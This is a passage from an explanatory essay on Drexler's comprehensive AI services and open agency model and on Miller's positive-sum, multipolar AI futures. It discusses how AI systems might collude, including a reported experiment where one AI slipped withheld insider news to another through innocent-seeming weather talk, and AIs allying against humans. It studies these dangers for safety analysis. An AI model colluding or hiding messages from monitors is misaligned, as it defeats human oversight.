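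Drexler also expected powerful people to keep important decisions for themselves. A military commander might use AI to plan an operation, but would want to see several options with different risks to civilians rather than have a machine guess which was preferable. Drexler argued that strategy unfolds slowly enough to leave time for such choices.

This argument is less convincing for fast decisions. In stock trading or defense against a cyberattack, anyone who stops to approve each step may lose to a rival who doesn't. Even in slower work, many customers would like to state a goal and come back when the job is done. McCluskey thought CAIS was compatible with the trends in AI, but that it would be reckless to assume it would happen by default.

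### Could many services act as one agent?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubted that dividing a system into services would help. He expected that either the services would miss what matters about intelligence, or one of them would contain enough AGI to bring back the whole problem. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that even separate AGIs could end up acting as a single powerful agent by reading one another's code and agreeing on a common goal.

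Drexler replied that his argument does not assume limits on how intelligent each system is. It relies on making collusion difficult, and his 2019 report suggests several ways to do this:

- Different systems propose competing answers.
- Different critics look for errors, since any one of them could expose a deception.
- The proposers and critics have independent or opposing objectives.
- Fixed copies of a system work on many problems without remembering the earlier ones.
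- Each system receives only the information relevant to its task.

An AI system without memory can't return a favor, and one that knows little about its situation will struggle to coordinate with others. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, Drexler added that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among people. He thought that deliberately making AI systems different from one another could almost guarantee that they would fail to collude.

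McCluskey considered the burden of these precautions reasonable, but doubted that typical software developers would accept it unless many people were worried about collusion. He estimated a 50 percent chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution. Drexler acknowledges in his report that researchers need to do more research on how to keep combined services from behaving like an agent.

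### The open agency model

Large language models soon made narrow services look less typical of AI, because the same model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a chemical reaction. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler adapted his proposal by dividing the work by role instead of by ability.

Suppose a company wants to build a factory. It asks AI models for several plans, and other models compare and criticize them. People use these reviews to choose a plan. Agents then carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the work and suggest changes. Drexler notes that very capable general models could fill any or all of these roles. Companies already divide work among people in a similar way. Even if the accountant who keeps the accounts is able to audit them, the company has someone else do it.

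This arrangement makes plans easier to inspect, because the systems have to write them out for others to use. Drexler adds that people can reject plans that are poorly explained. Catching a harmful plan with a convincing explanation is harder, and depends on good critics that work independently of the planner.

Drexler has developed these ideas since 2024 in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. In one from January 2025, he argues that people can use advanced AI safely without trusting it. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from evolved creatures, and that AI is different. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which looks back on two years of the essays, states that "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". The idea is close to what he and Miller wrote in 1988, and it is a good reason not to assume that AI must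 have an animal's drive to survive. But an AI system could still do great harm while pursuing a goal that it acquired in training or that a person gave it.

### AI agents in 2026

By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams. At the companies that develop them, they write much of the code and do a growing share of the research. This supports Drexler's prediction that people would automate AI research task by task. The agents are also products that do jobs for customers, as he expected.

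Drexler was less accurate in predicting how general a single system would be. Training a model to predict text turned out to teach it both organic chemistry and ancient Greek. His open agency model allows for such general systems, but one that plans a long job and carries it out itself combines roles he wanted to separate. In 2023 he warned that agents based on language models were opaque and perhaps a poor starting point for safe AI.

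Today's teams of AI agents also lack some of Drexler's protections against collusion. They often consist of copies of one company's model, so a critic may miss the same mistake as the planner. An agent on a long job needs a memory of its earlier work and often a good deal of information about the wider project. These differences weaken Drexler's reasons for thinking that the copies couldn't collude, though they don't mean that the copies will.

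Having many agents doesn't necessarily divide power in Miller's sense. If one company controls a thousand copies of an agent, they are more like the staff of a single firm than the participants in a market. Competition between AI companies divides power to some extent, as does having different customers direct the agents. How much protection this gives depends on whether those customers and rival companies can stop an agent, or its owner, from overstepping its rights.

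## Positive-sum futures with many AIs: proposals and objections, 2017 to 2026

Dividing power among many AI systems makes a takeover harder, but it doesn't give the systems or their owners a reason to get along. Drexler and Miller both look for that reason in gains that everyone can share.

### Pareto improvements and Paretotopia

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Suppose Ana earns $100 a day from her orchard and Ben earns $100 a day with his truck. If Ben drives Ana's fruit to a better market, they earn $260 a day between them. This is a Pareto improvement if Ana gets $140 and Ben gets $120, but not if Ana gets $170 and Ben gets $90, because Ben then earns $10 less than before even though the total is the same.

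Paretotopia is Drexler's word for a future in which very large gains let nearly all parties end up much better off. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to effective altruists in London, asked what would happen to conflict over resources if AI made a thousandfold expansion possible. He compared this with growth of 50 percent. If two parties start with 50 units each, the possible outcomes are:

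| Total | Each party's holding after an equal split | Holdings if one party takes 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no growth) | 50 | 90 and 10 |
| 150 (50 percent growth) | 75 | 135 and 15 |
| 100,000 (thousandfold growth) | 50,000 | 90,000 and 10,000 |

The party that gets the small share falls from 50 units to 15 with 50 percent growth, but ends up with 200 times its starting amount with thousandfold growth. Drexler said in earnest that billionaires could stay on top and build starships, while the world's poor would have "only" orbital spacecraft.

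That explains why the weaker party might accept an unequal split, but Drexler also needs to explain why the stronger party wouldn't fight for more. He assumes that the value of wealth is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling is worth the same to its owner. But on that assumption, raising one's share from 50 to 90 percent is worth as much after thousandfold growth as before, since it multiplies one's holdings by 1.8 either way. Drexler acknowledges the problem in a note to a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He replies that most people would be much keener to go from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million.

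His other argument, "greed brings risk", holds even if the value of wealth is logarithmic. Count each tenfold increase in wealth as one point. After thousandfold growth, an equal split is worth 3 points to each party and a 90 percent share is worth 3.26. If a failed attempt to grab the larger share would destroy all the growth and leave both parties with their original 50 units, the attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 92 percent. With 50 percent growth, the threshold is 41 percent.

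This result holds only if the fight puts the growth itself at risk. If the loser would still get 10 percent of the larger total, a party should grab whenever its chance of winning is above 73 percent, however large the total is. Abundance is therefore a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war, which could wreck everything, but a much weaker reason to avoid a quick takeover that leaves the factories running.

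In his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that nobody can be confident of winning an AI race, because rivals may have secret capabilities and no one knows how a conflict between AI systems would go. He also says that abundance "doesn't address security", and he noted in 2024 that it doesn't satisfy people who want power over others. He doesn't expect governments to plan for any of this yet. He wants analysts to work out agreements in advance, so that officials can turn to them when events discredit their existing policies.

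### Voluntary cooperation with AI players

Miller developed his version of a positive-sum future with Peterson and Duettmann in the 2017 paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* and the book *Gaming the Future*. Drexler did not co-write either, though both draw on his work. In the book's acknowledgments, Duettmann credits Miller with originally working out the key ideas of Paretotopia "in collaboration with Eric Drexler".

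Drexler starts from a future jump in resources, while Miller and his co-authors start from the deals people already make. People usually agree to a deal only if they expect to benefit, so voluntary deals tend to produce Pareto improvements. Peterson and colleagues call this tendency a "tropism", a biological term for growth in a particular direction, such as a plant's growth toward light. They think civilization already grows, imperfectly, in directions that benefit people, and that strengthening this process would be safer than replacing it with an AI that pursues a designed goal.

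The book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, proposes admitting AIs to this process under the same rules as everyone else, so an AI would need consent to use what belongs to others. AIs could also make cooperation easier for people. For example, Alice and Bob might each have an AI assistant that hands over its owner's half of a project once the other half arrives. If Alice and Bob can both inspect the assistants' code, they don't have to rely on each other's promises.

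Miller and his co-authors also see having many AIs as a way to avoid war. A government that expects a rival to have an unstoppable AI soon has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI turns out to be impossible. That reason disappears if no AI can dominate the others.

A rule that deals must be voluntary is hard to apply to their effects on outsiders. In *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, McCluskey points out that every computer gives off waste heat. A very large population of AIs could warm the Earth enough to restrict biological life, even if every deal among them were voluntary. Someone would have to decide whether people have a right to a cool planet, and how much heat each AI may release.

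### Miller's argument from minorities

Miller gave a newer version of the case in Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*. He wants the world to contain many kinds of minds, built in different ways and with different goals. Each would then be a minority. An AI that wanted to study distant stars, for example, would need telescopes, electricity and rockets that others controlled, and the best way to get them would usually be to trade for them.

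The argument doesn't require the AI to be kind, which is an advantage when nobody can be sure what an AI wants. But it assumes that taking things by force is difficult and that no group of AIs is strong enough to ignore everyone else. *Welcome New Players* similarly warns that the expectation of voluntary dealing could collapse if one party grew nearly as large as the rest of the world.

In the talk, which Foresight Institute posted in February 2025, Miller also argued against relying on secrecy. AI companies try to stop their models from revealing dangerous ideas, but anyone can run an open-source model outside those controls. He thinks that if a model can work out an idea through problem-solving ability alone, keeping the idea secret can help only for a very short time. He wants society to be able to withstand the publication of such ideas.

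Miller's example of a better strategy is the cypherpunks, programmers who spread strong encryption in the 1990s despite opposition from the US government. They wrote the software and got people to use it, until officials had to accept it. He wants developers to do the same with secure systems and open-source AI.

Encryption, however, mainly protects its users, while an open-source AI model can also help an attacker. The effect of releasing a model therefore depends on whether defenders can prepare in time. Programmers can often fix a published software flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute, so even a short period of secrecy could save many lives when defenders need a vaccine.

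### Computers that defenders can secure

Miller thinks defenders can have a lasting advantage in computing. With good encryption, a little extra work by the defender makes enormously more work for an attacker. His example for operating systems is seL4, a microkernel, the small core that controls how programs use the machine. Its developers proved mathematically that the code meets its security requirements. Miller says the proof took much more effort than writing the software.

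A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, while testing can only show that particular attacks fail. A more intelligent attacker therefore gains nothing against a proven system unless an assumption is false. According to Peterson and colleagues, seL4 also withstood an attack by a team of professional testers that no other software had survived.

One assumption is that the hardware behaves as its designers intended. A manufacturer could hide a trap door in a chip, and ordinary chips have weaknesses too. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour debate moderated by Peterson, covers an attack called Rowhammer. By repeatedly accessing one part of a memory chip, a program can change adjacent data that the operating system doesn't allow it to touch.

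In 2017 Peterson and colleagues described a way to make trap doors much harder to hide. Their method arranges the processor's circuits differently on each reprogrammable chip, so that no single hidden change could corrupt most of the chips. But they estimated that such chips would perform at least ten times worse for their cost, and observed that companies rarely adopt security software that costs even 3 percent more. So the obstacle is as much economic as technical. Drexler's *Framework* offers some hope for software, since he expects AI models to write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct.

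A secure foundation doesn't protect people from mistakes in the programs that run on it. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 a thief used a flaw in the fund's code to take about $60 million, while Ethereum worked as designed. Users can also make mistakes by approving requests they don't understand. Miller calls this an "alignment problem in the small", and Foresight's Norm Hardy Prize rewards work on helping people understand what they are authorizing.

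These gaps matter more as AI improves. According to Foresight Institute's summary of another Miller talk, the infrastructure people use to cooperate has "extremely bad security", and the limits of human effort have so far held attackers back. AI is now weakening that protection.

### Would AIs side with one another?

Many AIs could still form a single alliance. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers a case where several laboratories have AIs of similar ability. These AIs might disagree about what to do with the world but agree that people are in the way. Miller's argument explains why an AI in a minority would want partners, but not why those partners would include people.

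McCluskey expects AIs to cooperate better with each other than with people, partly because they could exchange complicated ideas without putting them into words. He compares people's position to that of cats. Cats are good at getting individual owners to feed and pet them, but they can't influence the decision when people work together to have them spayed.

*Welcome New Players* acknowledges the danger. It describes an experiment in which De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose the news, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and changed its investment advice, although the message looked innocent to people.

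Yudkowsky sees AIs' ability to read one another's code as a danger, but it could also help people. Suppose two AIs each loyally serve one country. If neither country builds a new weapon, each gets a benefit of 10. If only one builds it, that country gets 12 and the other gets 2. If both build it, each gets 4. Each country does better by building the weapon, whether or not the other builds it, so two loyal AIs would leave both countries with 4. If each AI could check from the other's code that it would hold back in return, both countries could get 10. *Welcome New Players* cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that AIs with open code might cooperate in cases like this. The same ability could also help AIs keep an agreement against people, who have no source code to show.

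Drexler's main safeguard against collusion, giving AIs opposing jobs, suits a company or government that controls a whole project. It is less helpful in the open world Miller wants, where AIs with different owners can choose their own partners and nobody assigns critics. McCluskey says that *Gaming the Future* gives little advice on preventing collusion.

### What people could offer

People can bargain with AIs only if they have something the AIs want. *Welcome New Players* answers with comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or check 200 invoices in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or check 10 invoices. The AI gives up half a report for each invoice it checks, but the person gives up only a tenth of a report. The AI can therefore gain by leaving some invoices to the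 person.

But the person may not earn enough to live on. At $1 an hour, the AI checks invoices for half a cent each, so nobody would pay the person more than 5 cents an hour. Peterson and colleagues accept that human skills may have little or no economic value once AGI is widespread. They argue that people will then need capital, which should earn very high returns in a fast-growing economy.

Peterson and colleagues propose Inheritance Day, which Drexler first described in *Engines of Creation*. On a single day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, with the right to sell it. Because nobody owns those resources yet, the plan takes nothing from existing owners. Their plan would keep most of each share in trust and release it gradually, so that people could learn to manage it. Peterson and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to define an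 equal share of such varied resources. People could also lose their jobs long before shares in distant resources such as asteroids could be sold for much.

An income would not replace workers' power to refuse orders. *Liberty by Design* points out that most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, but a leader with an automated army wouldn't need them. Such a leader could also ignore people's titles to property in space. Drexler recognized this problem in his original proposal, which paired the inheritance with "active shields", automated defenses that would protect people from attack and theft.

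### When attack is cheaper than defense

Such defenses may be hard to build. Miller said in 2024 that the balance between attack and defense is much trickier in the physical world than in computing. Where attackers have the advantage, he thinks the only ways to counter the danger may be very unpleasant. Biological weapons are an example, since a few people in a small laboratory could make them. Peterson and colleagues estimated that preventing such attacks would require as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. To limit abuse, they suggested a network of automated monitors with no single owner, which would reveal information to people only when it detected signs of danger agreed on beforehand.

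Drexler argues that defense can succeed even when it costs more than attack. If stopping a $1 billion attack takes $5 billion of defenses, a rich enough society can pay for them. But rivals often can't tell a defensive buildup from preparations to attack, so they arm in response. According to a commenter on *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Drexler's answer is to improve verification so that countries can prove their new systems are purely defensive. Drexler's *Framework* suggests inspections that reveal agreed facts while protecting other secrets, using tools such as automatic redaction and limits on what inspectors may ask.

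This could slow an arms race, but it would not make every defense affordable or fast enough. The changeover would also be dangerous, because a country that completed its defenses first might attack without fearing retaliation, and its rivals might strike before it finished. Peterson and colleagues recognized the same problem in 2017 when they proposed a shared defense against nanotechnology weapons. They wanted all sides to deploy it at once, but wrote that they saw "no simple answer" to the temptation to strike first.
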